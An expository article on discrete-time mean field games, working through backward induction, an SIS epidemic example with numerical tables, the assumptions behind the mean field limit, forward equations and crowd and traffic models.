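# Mean field games: transition dynamics, running rewards and finite-horizon return for many identical agents

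## Background: a decision problem with one agent

A mean field game is a mathematical model of a very large number of identical agents. Each agent's prospects depend on the others only through their distribution, such as the share of drivers on each road or the share of a city's inhabitants who are ill. Two groups developed the theory independently in 2006 and 2007: the mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and the control theorists Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines. The central idea comes from statistical physics, where physicists replace the many interactions among particles with a single average field. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) lists applications including crowd motion, road traffic, epidemics, finance and energy production.

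Much of the literature uses continuous time, which leads to partial differential equations. With discrete time steps and finitely many states, the same ideas need little more than addition and multiplication. According to *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026), an introductory monograph on the discrete theory, Diogo Gomes, Joana Mohr and Rafael Souza first studied this version in 2010.

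One agent among millions cannot noticeably shift the population distribution, so it can take the distribution's path over time as given and choose the actions that are best for itself. This problem is a Markov decision process, which operations researchers have studied since the 1950s, and every mean field game contains one.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent who acts repeatedly under uncertainty. In its finite-horizon form it has six ingredients:

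- a finite set of states, where the state s_t records whatever matters about the agent's situation at time t;
- a finite set of actions, from which the agent picks a_t at each time t;
- a horizon T, so that time runs through t = 0, 1, ..., T;
- an initial distribution μ_0, which gives the probability of each starting state;
- a transition kernel P_t(s' | s, a), the probability that an agent who takes action a in state s at time t will be in state s' at time t + 1;
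- a reward r_t(s, a), a number that may be negative, in which case it is a cost.

"Markov" refers to the transition kernel. The probability distribution of the next state depends on the current state and action, but not on how the agent reached that state.

The agent's plan is a policy π = (π_0, ..., π_T), where π_t(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s at time t. A policy is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in every state at every time. The agent wants the policy with the highest return, which is the expected total of its rewards:

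J(π) = E[ r_0(s_0, a_0) + γ r_1(s_1, a_1) + ... + γ^T r_T(s_T, a_T) ].

The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less, except at γ = 1, where all rewards count equally.

Some authors end the sum at T − 1 and others at T, which is a common source of off-by-one errors. The calculations below follow Guo and Laurière, who give a reward at every time t = 0, ..., T, so the agent acts T + 1 times and collects T + 1 rewards. Its last action, a_T, cannot affect any later reward, so many authors let the final reward depend only on the final state. In the epidemic game below, the last action still carries a penalty, so the final reward depends on it too.

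### The value function and backward induction

One could in principle find the best policy by computing the return of every deterministic policy, but the number of policies quickly becomes too large. With two states, two actions and T = 2, there are six combinations of time and state, hence 2^6 = 64 deterministic policies. With T = 50 there are 2^102, about 5 × 10^30.

Backward induction avoids the list by starting with the last period. Sargent and Stachurski (2024) introduce it in *Dynamic Programming* with an unemployed worker who receives a random wage offer w in each period. The worker can accept the offer and keep that wage for good, or reject it, collect unemployment compensation c and wait for another offer. In the last period there is nothing to wait for, so the worker takes the larger of w and c. One period earlier, accepting brings w now and a discounted w in the last period. Rejecting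 brings c now plus the discounted average of what the worker would get in the last period, which is already known from the previous step. Adding an earlier third period requires only one more comparison of the same kind.

The number that passes from each step to the one before it is the value function. V_t(s) is the highest expected total of rewards that an agent can still collect from time t onwards if it is in state s at time t. At the horizon only the immediate reward is left:

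V_T(s) = max over a of r_T(s, a).

At every earlier time the agent weighs the immediate reward against what the next state will be worth:

V_t(s) = max over a of [ r_t(s, a) + γ × Σ_s' P_t(s' | s, a) V_{t+1}(s') ].

The second line is the Bellman equation. The quantity in square brackets is the value of action a in state s at time t, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. Working from t = T − 1 down to t = 0, one computes this value for every action in each state, keeps the largest, and records the action that produced it. The recorded actions form an optimal policy. With T = 50, two states and two actions, this requires computing 200 action values.

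The method works because of the Markov property. Given the agent's state at time t, the best way to continue does not depend on how the agent reached that state. A single number for each state and time, the best expected return from there, can therefore summarize the future.

An agent also gains nothing by randomising, because the value of a mixture of actions is a weighted average of their values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. When states, actions and the horizon are all finite, some action always attains the largest value, so a deterministic optimal policy always exists. If two actions tie for the largest value, either is optimal, and so is any mixture of the two. Guo and Laurière note that this guarantee needs further assumptions when the state space, action space or horizon is infinite.

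Backward induction finds the best action in every state at every time, including states that the agent will never enter. This is more than the problem requires, because a policy that maximises J from a given initial distribution can take any action in those states without losing return.

### The rules of the epidemic game

Cui and Koeppl (2021) tested algorithms for mean field games on a small epidemic model in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted the susceptible-infected-susceptible model of epidemiology, in which recovery brings no immunity and the same person can fall ill repeatedly. Their version has since become a standard test case. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022) ran it with a horizon of 50 steps in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*, and Guo and Laurière ran it with horizons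 of 50 and 100 steps.

An agent is either susceptible or infected. At each time it either goes out or keeps its distance, and the following rules apply:

- An infected agent recovers, and so becomes susceptible again, with probability 0.3. Otherwise it stays infected.
- A susceptible agent who goes out catches the disease with probability 0.81 times the infected share of the population.
- A susceptible agent who keeps its distance stays healthy for certain.
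- Each time step spent infected costs 1, and each time step of distancing costs 0.5.

As a formula, the reward is −1 if the agent is infected, minus a further 0.5 if it keeps its distance, and zero for a healthy agent who goes out. An infected agent who distances therefore pays 1.5. (Laurière and colleagues print the distancing cost in their 2022 paper as if it depended on the state, but this must be a slip, since distancing is an action, and Cui and Koeppl charge it to the action.)

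In this simplified model, the risk of infection depends on how many people are infected but not on what they do. An infected agent who stays at home is as contagious as one who goes to a party. Distancing does not speed up recovery either, so an infected agent who distances loses 0.5 in reward and gains nothing, and only susceptible agents have a real decision to make.

### Solving the game for one agent

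In the full game, the infected share changes over time as agents fall ill and recover. Holding it fixed turns the game into an ordinary MDP. Cui and Koeppl start with 60% of the population infected, so we keep the share at 0.6. A susceptible agent who goes out catches the disease with probability 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.486. We set γ = 1 and T = 2, so the agent makes three decisions, at times 0, 1 and 2.

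Time 2 is the last step, so only the immediate reward matters. A susceptible agent gets 0 by going out and −0.5 by distancing, so it goes out, and V_2(susceptible) = 0. It may well catch the disease, but the illness would begin at time 3, after the game ends. An infected agent gets −1 by going out and −1.5 by distancing, so it also goes out, and V_2(infected) = −1.

At time 1, a susceptible agent that goes out receives a reward of 0 and is infected at time 2 with probability 0.486, so its expected return is 0.486 × (−1) = −0.486. If it distances, it receives −0.5 and is certain to be healthy at time 2, for a return of −0.5, so going out is slightly better. An infected agent that goes out has an expected return of −1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −1.7, and distancing lowers this by 0.5.

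At time 0 the same comparison comes out the other way. Going out is worth

0.486 × (−1.7) + 0.514 × (−0.486) = −1.076,

while distancing is worth −0.5 now plus −0.486 for a susceptible agent at time 1, which makes −0.986. The susceptible agent keeps its distance. The complete set of action values is small enough to print:

| Time | State | Go out | Keep distance | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
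| 2 | susceptible | 0 | −0.5 | go out |
| 2 | infected | −1 | −1.5 | go out |
| 1 | susceptible | −0.486 | −0.5 | go out |
| 1 | infected | −1.7 | −2.2 | go out |
| 0 | susceptible | −1.076 | −0.986 | keep distance |
| 0 | infected | −2.336 | −2.836 | go out |

The infection risk is 0.486 and distancing lowers the reward by 0.5 at both time 0 and time 1, but an earlier infection does more damage. An agent who is infected at time 2 is worse off than a healthy one by 1, for a single step of illness. An agent who is infected at time 1 is worse off by 1.7 − 0.486 = 1.214, because the illness may last. Distancing is worthwhile when the risk times the damage exceeds 0.5. This product is 0.590 for the decision at time 0 and 0.486 for the decision at time 1, so distancing is worthwhile only at time 0.

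Distancing lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 in every state, so an agent that maximized only that reward would never distance. Distancing can be worthwhile only because it can raise the value of the next state.

The stakes are modest. If the agent's own starting state is also random, infected with probability 0.6, its return is the average of the two values at time 0:

0.4 × (−0.986) + 0.6 × (−2.336) = −1.796.

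Going out at every time would give −1.832, so the optimal policy gains 0.036. The choice at time 1 is sensitive to the share, because holding the share at 0.62 would make the risk 0.502, and the susceptible agent would then distance at time 1 as well.

A longer horizon mostly adds distancing at the start. If we work backward from the end with the infected share still at 0.6, the damage from an infection rises from 1 to 1.214, then 1.350, then 1.445, and levels off near 1.667. Distancing is worthwhile once the damage exceeds about 1.03. With T = 50, a susceptible agent would therefore distance at every time from 0 to 48 and go out at the last two. Cui and Koeppl computed an approximate solution of the full game, where the infected share changes, and also found that distancing was no longer worthwhile near the end.

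### When the others decide too

Holding the infected share fixed at 0.6 is unrealistic, because that share consists of other agents who face the same decision. When agents affect one another, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

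The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, which Guo and Laurière present with two suspects, Ted and Jack, whom the police question separately. Each entry gives Ted's payoff and then Jack's, in years of prison with a minus sign:

| | Jack confesses | Jack stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ted confesses** | −3, −3 | 0, −5 |
| **Ted stays silent** | −5, 0 | −1, −1 |

Ted does better to confess whether Jack confesses (−3 against −5) or stays silent (0 against −1). The same holds for Jack, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to confess, although both would serve less time if both stayed silent.

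Ted takes Jack's choice as fixed and looks for the best reply, and the same procedure works in games that unfold over time. Guo and Laurière point out that once the other players' policies are fixed, each player faces a standard MDP. One can therefore test a proposed equilibrium by solving each player's MDP with backward induction and checking whether the player's proposed policy attains the highest return.

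## Identical agents and the population distribution

The prisoner's dilemma has only two players, so each can work out the best reply to anything the other might do. With a thousand players, working out a best reply becomes impractical if a player's prospects can depend on what each of the other 999 is doing. Mean field games stay manageable because they restrict how players can affect one another.

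### The game with N players

Suppose that N players play the epidemic game. Player i has its own state s^i_t and chooses its own action a^i_t. The others affect it only through the empirical distribution, which is the share of players in each state:

μ^N_t(s) = (number of players in state s at time t) / N.

Player i moves to state s' with probability P_t(s' | s^i_t, a^i_t, μ^N_t) and receives the reward r(s^i_t, a^i_t, μ^N_t). These are the transition kernel and reward of an MDP with one extra input, the population distribution μ^N_t. In Guo and Laurière's version, the players' starting states are drawn independently from the same distribution μ_0, and their next states are independent given everyone's current state and action.

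If six of ten players are infected, a susceptible player who goes out faces the same infection risk as the single agent did, 0.486, but the infected share can now change. If two of the six recover and nobody else becomes infected, the risk at the next step is 0.81 × 4/10 = 0.324.

Each player counts itself in these shares. Six infected players are 60% of all ten players but 67% of the other nine, which would give a risk of 0.54. With 600 of 1,000 players infected, the two conventions give risks of 0.4860 and 0.4865, and they agree in the limit as the number of players goes to infinity.

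### Three assumptions

To replace N players with a mean field, one needs three assumptions, which are easy to run together because the standard examples satisfy all of them. The players are homogeneous if they share the same rules, meaning the same transition kernel and the same reward function. They are anonymous if names do not matter, so that swapping any two of the others makes no difference to a player. And each player is negligible if its effect on the others vanishes as N grows. Small changes to the epidemic game break different combinations of the three:

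| Version of the epidemic game | Same rules | Names do not matter | One agent negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | yes | yes | yes |
| Half the agents recover quickly, half slowly | no | yes | yes |
| Everyone has many weak contacts, stronger with people nearby | yes | no | yes |
| The city closes while anyone at all is infected | yes | yes | no |
| Agents stand in a ring and infect only their two neighbours | yes | no | no |
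| One employer decides for a fifth of the population | no | no | no |

**Two types of agent.** Suppose half the population recovers with probability 0.5 per step and the other half with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but the infected share no longer determines what happens next. If 60% of the population is infected, made up of all of the fast half and a fifth of the slow half, 26% of the population recovers at the next step. If the same 60% is made up of all of the slow half and a fifth of the fast half, only 10% does. The two types also have different incentives, since an infection lowers a slow recoverer's expected return more, so no single agent can represent both types.

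When there are few types and each has many members, adding the type to the state as a part that never changes makes every agent follow the same rules again. The epidemic game then has four states (fast or slow, susceptible or infected). Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, allowed for a finite number of classes of agents from the start, with a uniform population as a special case. Więcek (2023), in *Multiple-Population Discrete-Time Mean Field Games with Discounted and Total Payoffs*, proved that equilibria exist in discrete-time games with multiple populations.

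**Neighbours on a network.** Ten agents form a ring, and a susceptible agent who goes out has an infection risk of 0.81 times the infected share of its two neighbours. If agents 3 to 8 are infected, agent 1 has no risk, because its neighbours are agents 2 and 10. If agents 2, 10 and any four of agents 3 to 9 are infected, its risk is 0.81. The infected share of the population is 60% in both cases, so agent 1 can infer very little about its risk from that share. The same holds in a ring of a million agents, because each neighbour still accounts for half of the risk.

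Unequal contacts are less of a problem when each agent has many contacts and none has much influence. In *The NCE (Mean Field) Principle With Locality Dependent Cost Interactions*, Huang, Caines and Malhamé (2010) let each agent weight the states of the others differently, for instance by distance. (NCE stands for Nash certainty equivalence, their name for the mean field approach.) They still found an approximate Nash equilibrium in which agents do not need to track one another. Where many agents share each location, the location can also be made part of the state, as in models of crowds. This does not work for the ring, because each location holds only one agent.

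**A large player.** In the original game, one more infected agent raises everybody else's risk by 0.81/N, which is 0.081 with ten agents and less than one in a million with a million agents. Suppose instead that one employer decides whether a fifth of the population goes out, and that 60% of its staff are infected, as in the population at large. Its susceptible staff make up 8% of the population. By keeping them at home, the employer prevents infections in 0.08 × 0.486, or 3.9%, of the population at the next step, regardless of the population's size. The employer therefore cannot take the path of the epidemic as given, and everyone else has to anticipate what it will do. Laurière and colleagues describe two ways to model this. One is a Nash equilibrium between the "major" player and a mean field of "minor" ones, and the other is a game in which the major player moves first and the others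 respond.

A single agent can affect everyone's reward even in a very large population. Suppose a city closes whenever at least one person is infected, which lowers everyone's reward by 0.5. All agents follow the same rules and only the infected share matters, but the last infected person's recovery raises every inhabitant's reward by 0.5. This happens because the reward jumps as the share leaves zero. For one agent to be negligible, the rules must also respond gradually to the distribution. Guo and Laurière require rewards that are continuous in the distribution when they show that a mean field equilibrium is nearly an equilibrium for many players.

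### From 2^N joint states to one number

With ten players and two states there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible joint states, one for each way of saying who is infected and who is not. There are only 11 possible infected counts, from 0 to 10. A count of six corresponds to 210 different joint states, and a susceptible player has no reason to tell them apart. The saving grows quickly with N:

| | Joint states | Possible distributions | Numbers needed in the limit |
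|---|---|---|---|
| 10 players, 2 states | 1,024 | 11 | 1 |
| 100 players, 2 states | 1.3 × 10^30 | 101 | 1 |
| 100 players, 3 states | 5.2 × 10^47 | 5,151 | 2 |

In the limit, the infected share can be any number between 0 and 1, and the susceptible share is the rest. With three states, one needs two shares to specify the distribution.

The limit also removes a source of randomness. If six of ten players are infected and the other four go out, the next count can be anything from 0 to 10, and a careful player would have to plan for every case. In a very large population the individual accidents average out. Probability theorists call results of this kind "propagation of chaos", and Guo and Laurière note that they often make the empirical distribution converge to a deterministic path. Someone who knows the starting distribution and everyone's policy can then compute the whole flow in advance.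 (Shocks that hit everyone at once, such as a new variant of the disease, do not average out, and models with such "common noise" need a random flow.)

### The representative agent

When the population is infinite and every agent uses the same policy, μ_t(s) is both the share of the population in state s at time t and the probability that one agent, picked at random at the start, is in state s at that time. Huang and colleagues took this idea from the physics of large particle systems, where the statistics of a single particle approximate the distribution of all the particles.

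This randomly picked agent is the representative agent, and its decision problem is the MDP in every mean field game. In the epidemic game, the agent is initially infected with probability 0.6 because 60% of the population is.

A representative agent is in one state at a time, even when 60% of the population is infected; it is not an average of the population. Identical agents have the same rules and usually the same policy, but they can be in different states. If two susceptible agents both go out when the risk is 0.486, one may catch the disease while the other does not. The same policy can then prescribe different actions for them, because it depends on each agent's own state.

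Agents in the same state can also act differently. If half of the susceptible agents go out, each agent may have tossed a coin, or half may always go out while the others never do. In a very large population, both cases give the same number of new infections at the next step, so the model does not have to specify which one occurs.

Sometimes identical agents cannot all do the same thing in equilibrium. The survey by Laurière and colleagues includes a population version of rock-paper-scissors. Under the usual rules, a player who chooses rock earns the share of the population that plays scissors minus the share that plays paper, and the other choices work the same way. The survey's formulas have the signs reversed, which does not affect the argument. If everyone played rock, any one player would do better with paper. If a third of the population plays each, every choice earns zero and nobody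 gains by switching.

### Distributions of states and distributions of actions

The epidemic game uses only the distribution of states. Suppose instead that only infected people who go out can infect others. The risk for a susceptible agent who goes out then becomes 0.81 × ν_t(infected, go out), where ν_t(s, a) is the share of the population in state s taking action a at time t.

This joint distribution contains more information than the separate distributions of states and actions. Suppose 60% of the population is infected and 70% goes out. If all the healthy people and half of the infected go out, then ν_t(infected, go out) = 0.3 and the risk is 0.243. If all the infected and a quarter of the healthy go out, then ν_t(infected, go out) = 0.6 and the risk is 0.486. Summing ν_t over actions gives the distribution of states, μ_t(s) = Σ_a ν_t(s, a), but recovering ν_t from μ_t requires knowing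 the policy.

The new rule does not change how agents play the epidemic game. An infected agent who stays at home still loses 0.5, and the infections it prevents are too few to change its own prospects. So every infected agent goes out, ν_t(infected, go out) equals μ_t(infected), and the risk is unchanged. In a game with ten players, infected agents would have some reason to accept the loss, because keeping others healthy lowers their own risk of reinfection once they recover. The two rules would also give different results in a large population if infected agents had a private reason to stay home, such as a fever that makes going out unpleasant.

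In other games, agents affect one another through their actions, as traders do through prices, which depend on what they buy and sell. In an example from the survey by Laurière and colleagues, people choose where on a beach to put their towels, and each wants to be near the ice cream stall but away from the crowd. The people in this game have no state, so the population distribution is the distribution of towel positions. Games in which agents interact through the joint distribution of states and actions are called "extended mean field games" or "mean field games of controls". Guo and Laurière define their model with ν_t throughout and write μ_t when only the states matter.

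### Games with a continuum of players

Economists studied games with infinitely many players well before the term "mean field games" existed. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, represented the players by a continuum, such as the points of the interval from 0 to 1. The size of a group of players is then its length. A single point has length zero, so one player has no influence, but a group that fills a tenth of the interval does. An "atom" would be a single player of positive size, like the employer above, and the games are called non-atomic because they have none. Schmeidler had in mind situations such as elections and drivers choosing among several roads.

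He extended Nash's theorem on the existence of equilibria to these games. His main result was that there is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises if, roughly, each player's payoff depends on the others only through the share choosing each action. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players must randomise in equilibrium, but a continuum of players can split into thirds, with each third playing a different action.

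Players in a non-atomic game need not be identical, since each point of the interval can have its own payoff function. In that respect the game is more general than the basic mean field game. However, it requires an explicit description of who does what, as a function on the set of players, and this becomes awkward when chance is involved. Suppose that every player in the interval independently tosses a coin. We would like to say that half of them get heads, but the players who get heads generally form a set so scattered that it has no well-defined length. Mathematicians have found ways around this, but they require special probability spaces. The epidemic game would run into the difficulty at every step, since each susceptible agent who goes out faces its own toss.

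Laurière and colleagues consider the main advantage of mean field games to be that they avoid the continuum altogether. The equations contain one representative agent and a distribution. The 0.486 is the probability that this agent falls ill, and it also serves as the share of such agents who fall ill, without listing them. This requires the agents to be homogeneous and anonymous. Andreu Mas-Colell's *On a theorem of Schmeidler* (1984) had already taken a step in this direction for one-shot games by restating the model in terms of distributions instead of functions on the set of players. In the same year, Green's *Continuum and Finite-Player Noncooperative Models of Competition* defined precisely what it means for a non-atomic game to be the limit of games with finitely many players.

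### How the discrete-time model came about

The players in these early models choose only once. In *Anonymous Sequential Games* (working paper 1986, journal article 1988), Jovanovic and Rosenthal studied many anonymous players who act repeatedly in discrete time. They proved that an equilibrium exists when the distribution of the players' characteristics evolves without randomness, as it does in the epidemic game with infinitely many agents. In *Anonymous Sequential Games with Aggregate Uncertainty* (1989), Bergin and Bernhardt extended the result to distributions that evolve randomly.

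Much of what defines a mean field game was therefore in place by the late 1980s, but according to Więcek this work attracted much less attention than the continuous-time theory that followed. In their papers, Huang, Malhamé and Caines pointed out that most earlier work on very large games had been static. They came to the subject from engineering, where one motivating problem was controlling the transmission power of many wireless devices. A control scheme in which every device had to know the state of every other would be far too complicated, so they wanted one in which each device needs only local information. The name "mean field games" comes from Lasry and Lions.

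Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2009), in *Discrete mean field games*, adapted the approach of Lasry and Lions to discrete time and finitely many states. They found the discrete setting interesting in itself, and also wanted to understand the effects of discretising the continuous equations to solve them on a computer. Guo and Laurière credit this work as the first study of discrete mean field games, which is true of models that follow Lasry and Lions, but Jovanovic and Rosenthal had used discrete time two decades earlier.

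In the model of Gomes and colleagues, an agent in state i directly chooses its probabilities of moving to each state j, instead of taking a separate action. It incurs a cost that depends on this choice and on the population distribution. Laurière and colleagues observe that the version with actions is a bit more general, because actions influence the transition probabilities without necessarily letting the agent choose them freely. In the epidemic game, for instance, an infected agent recovers with probability 0.3 whatever action it takes.

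## Transitions that depend on the population

In the epidemic game, a susceptible agent's risk depends on the infected share, which results from all agents' infections and recoveries one step earlier. Tracking the population over time requires a rule for how a single agent moves given the current distribution, and an equation that applies this rule to compute the next distribution.

### The transition kernel

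The transition kernel P_t(s' | s, a, μ_t) gives the probability of moving from state s to state s' after action a, as in an MDP, but it also depends on the population distribution μ_t. In the epidemic game it has three cases:

| State at time t | Action | Probability of being infected at time t + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| susceptible | go out | 0.81 × μ_t(infected) |
| susceptible | keep distance | 0 |
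| infected | either | 0.7 |

Such a rule must give a valid probability for every distribution. If the factor were 1.5 instead of 0.81, an infected share of 0.7 would give a risk of 1.05. Guo and Laurière therefore require the factor to lie between 0 and 1.

The subscript t allows the transition rules to change over time, for example if a disease spreads more easily in winter. The epidemic game uses the same formula at every step, so an agent's risk changes only because μ_t does. The kernel also depends on the population only through its current distribution. If people became contagious one step after catching the disease, the infected share would no longer determine the risk, and the model would need a third state for the recently infected.

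### The forward equation

Suppose that everyone uses the policy π. At time t, a share μ_t(s) of the population is in state s, and a fraction π_t(a | s) of these agents choose action a. The share that is in state s and takes action a is therefore μ_t(s) π_t(a | s), which is the joint distribution ν_t(s, a). Of these agents, a fraction P_t(s' | s, a, μ_t) move to state s'. Adding up all the ways to arrive in s' gives the forward equation:

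μ_{t+1}(s') = Σ_s Σ_a μ_t(s) π_t(a | s) P_t(s' | s, a, μ_t).

For a single representative agent, the same equation is the law of total probability. Applying it T times from μ_0 gives the whole flow.

In the epidemic game, write i_t for the infected share and q_t for the fraction of susceptible agents who go out. The forward equation then reduces to one line:

i_{t+1} = 0.7 i_t + 0.81 q_t i_t (1 − i_t).

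The first term counts the infected agents who fail to recover, and the second counts new infections.

One can also average the kernel over the actions first, which gives a matrix of transition probabilities between states. *Bench-MFG* (2026), a collection of test problems for games whose population distribution stays constant, defines the dynamics this way. For instance, if everyone goes out while 60% are infected, the row for susceptible agents contains 0.514 and 0.486, and the row for infected agents contains 0.3 and 0.7. In their 2022 paper, Laurière and colleagues write the forward equation as such a matrix multiplying μ_t. They label the matrix with μ_t because its entries depend on that distribution.

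### Why the map is not linear

In an ordinary Markov chain the transition probabilities are fixed, so the next distribution is a linear function of the current one. Starting the chain from the average of two distributions gives the average of their next distributions.

If going out carried a risk of 0.405 regardless of how many people were ill, and everyone went out, an infected share of 0 would become 0.405 and a share of 1 would become 0.7. A share of 0.5 would become 0.5525, halfway between those two results.

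Under the actual rules, a share of 0 stays 0, because there is nobody to catch the disease from. A share of 1 still becomes 0.7. But a share of 0.5 becomes

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.405 = 0.5525,

and not 0.35, the average of 0 and 0.7.

Two towns of equal size, one entirely healthy and the other entirely infected, show where the difference comes from. If the towns are sealed off, the healthy one stays healthy and 70% of the other is still infected at the next step, so 35% of all inhabitants are infected. If the inhabitants mix, each healthy person has a 0.405 probability of infection, so a further 20.25% of all inhabitants become infected. An ordinary Markov chain cannot represent this effect, because each agent's transition probabilities don't depend on the other agents.

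The curve also turns down as the infected share approaches 100%. When everyone goes out, a population that is 90% infected is 70.3% infected at the next step, while one that is fully infected drops to 70%. The first figure is higher because the 10% who start healthy have a 73% chance of falling ill, while an infected person has a 70% chance of staying ill. With two states and fixed transition probabilities, the next infected share would be a linear function of the current one, so the curve could not rise and then fall.

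Probabilists call this kind of process a nonlinear Markov chain. The name can mislead, because only the population's distribution evolves nonlinearly. An agent who takes the flow as given still follows an ordinary Markov chain, with transition probabilities that change over time.

### Two trajectories of the epidemic

We start with 60% of the population infected, as in the one-agent version, but now let the share move. If everyone goes out at every step, 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of the population stays ill, and 0.4 × 0.486 = 0.1944 falls ill. The infected share at time 1 is 0.6144. The risk is now 0.81 × 0.6144 = 0.4977, so the share at time 2 is

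0.7 × 0.6144 + 0.3856 × 0.4977 = 0.6220.

The increase slows because, as the infected share rises, more agents recover and fewer susceptible ones remain to infect. Recoveries and new infections balance at a share of 17/27, or about 0.630. Near that level, the distance to it roughly halves at each step.

Now suppose that all susceptible agents keep their distance at time 0 and go out at time 1. Nobody falls ill at the first step, and the infected share drops to 0.42. At time 1 the risk is 0.81 × 0.42 = 0.3402, so the share at time 2 is

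0.7 × 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.3402 = 0.4913.

The epidemic comes back as soon as people go out again. If the game continued and nobody distanced, this population too would approach 0.630. One step of distancing postpones infections, and in a three-step game, postponing an infection can be worth as much as preventing it.

### One agent who deviates

If one agent goes out at every step while the rest of the population distances at time 0, its probability of being infected changes according to its own policy, but its risk of catching the infection depends on what everyone else does.

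At time 0 the agent is infected with probability 0.6, like anyone else. It goes out while 60% of the population is ill, so its probability of being infected at time 1 is 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.486 = 0.6144. Up to this point the result is the same as when everybody goes out. At time 1 the agent goes out into a population in which only 42% are ill, and its risk if susceptible is 0.3402. Its probability of being infected at time 2 is

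0.7 × 0.6144 + 0.3856 × 0.3402 = 0.5613.

| Time | Infected share if everyone goes out | Infected share if susceptible agents distance at time 0 | Probability that the lone deviator is infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6144 | 0.42 | 0.6144 |
| 2 | 0.6220 | 0.4913 | 0.5613 |

By time 2 the deviator is more likely to be ill than the people who distanced, but less likely than if everyone had gone out. It benefits from the others' caution and also avoids the loss of reward from distancing.

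The middle column is the population's flow, with or without the deviator. The last column is the deviator's own law, meaning the probability distribution of its state over time. Writing m_t for this law and π' for the deviator's policy, we have

m_{t+1}(s') = Σ_s Σ_a m_t(s) π'_t(a | s) P_t(s' | s, a, μ_t).

The deviator's law m_t replaces μ_t as the weight on each state, but the kernel still contains μ_t because the deviator interacts with the population, not with copies of itself. If π' is the policy that everyone else uses, m_t equals μ_t and the equation reduces to the forward equation. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) makes this distinction in its notation by using one operator that takes two distributions as inputs, one for the agents who move and one for the population around them.

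It is easy to confuse the two distributions in code. Putting the deviator's policy into the forward equation gives 0.6220 at time 2, which is the result if everyone deviates together. When only one agent deviates, the population's flow stays fixed, as it does in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) when a representative agent changes its policy.

In a finite population, the deviator does shift the flow a little, but one more infected agent raises everyone else's risk by only 0.81/N.

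Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016), in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, proved a general result of this kind. If one of N agents deviates arbitrarily while the others keep to the equilibrium policy, the empirical distribution at each time still converges to the equilibrium distribution as N grows. The proof moves forward one time step at a time. The deviator's direct weight in the distribution is 1/N, and because the kernel varies continuously with the distribution, a small disturbance at time t causes only a small one at time t + 1.

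### Crowds and traffic

In many mean field games, the population affects only the rewards, so the dynamics are simpler than in the epidemic game. Saldi and colleagues observed in 2016 that most earlier work on discrete-time mean field games was of this type.

In Guo and Laurière's crowd-motion example, agents walk on a grid. The state is the agent's position, and the action is to stay put or step to a neighbouring cell. In one version, people in a concert room of 15 by 15 cells want to get near two points at the bottom of the room. They receive a small penalty for moving and another that increases with the share of the population in their own cell. Sometimes a random push moves them one cell further.

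In a crowd model where agents do not block one another, an agent can move into the most crowded cell as easily as into an empty one, although crowding may lower its reward. The transition kernel therefore does not depend on the population distribution μ_t, and for a given policy the forward equation describes an ordinary Markov chain. The model is still a game because an agent's best move depends on where the others are.

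In Guo and Laurière's routing example, drivers travel through a small road network from a common origin to a common destination. A driver's state consists of the current road and the number of time steps left before the driver can leave it. The state must include the remaining time for the process to be Markov, because otherwise a driver who has just entered a road would look the same as one who is about to leave it. When the waiting time runs out, the driver chooses the next road, and the number of vehicles on that road determines the new waiting time.

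On the two roads that can become congested, the travel time is the empty-road time multiplied by 1 + v/4, where v is the number of vehicles on the road. The model represents the whole population as four vehicles, so v/4 is the share of the population on the road. A road that takes four steps when empty takes six with half the population on it and eight with everybody on it. A driver's travel time is set on entry, so drivers who enter later do not lengthen it.

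The reward is minus the arrival time, or −4.25 for a driver who has not arrived when the game ends. It does not depend on the number of other drivers, so congestion lowers a driver's reward only by delaying their arrival. The population therefore affects this game only through the transitions, unlike in the concert room, where it affects only the reward.

The traffic model differs from the epidemic game in two ways. First, Guo and Laurière count the vehicles after drivers have chosen their next road, so the waiting time depends on the joint distribution ν_t, and the kernel takes the form P_t(s' | s, a, ν_t). Second, the model rounds travel times to whole steps, so a tiny change in the share of drivers on a road can add a full step to the delay. The kernel is therefore not continuous in the distribution, although Guo and Laurière's theorem on the existence of equilibria requires continuity.

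Tracking only the share of drivers on each road saves a great deal of computing. Guo and Laurière timed twenty updates of an algorithm for the mean field game and twenty of a standard method for the game with N separate drivers. With 50 drivers, the mean field updates took about 0.08 seconds and the standard updates about 120 seconds. The time for the mean field game hardly changed with N. However, they matched the number of updates, not the accuracy of the solutions.

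Whether a crowd affects the reward or the transitions is partly the modeller's choice. In their survey, Laurière and colleagues describe pedestrian congestion as either requiring extra effort, which lowers the reward for the same movement, or reducing speed, which changes the transitions.

### Why population-dependent transitions are harder

When the transition kernel does not depend on the population, the flow each policy produces does not depend on what other agents do. If half the population follows one policy and half follows another, the combined flow is the average of the two flows. This is generally no longer true when transitions depend on the population.

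In the epidemic game, let half of the population go out at every step, while the susceptible agents in the other half distance at time 0. At time 1 the infected share is 0.5172, exactly the average of 0.6144 and 0.42, because both halves faced the same 60% at time 0. At time 2 the average of the two separate trajectories is 0.5566, but the share in the mixed population is

0.7 × 0.5172 + 0.4828 × 0.81 × 0.5172 = 0.5643.

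The two halves infect each other, so neither has the epidemic that it would have had alone.

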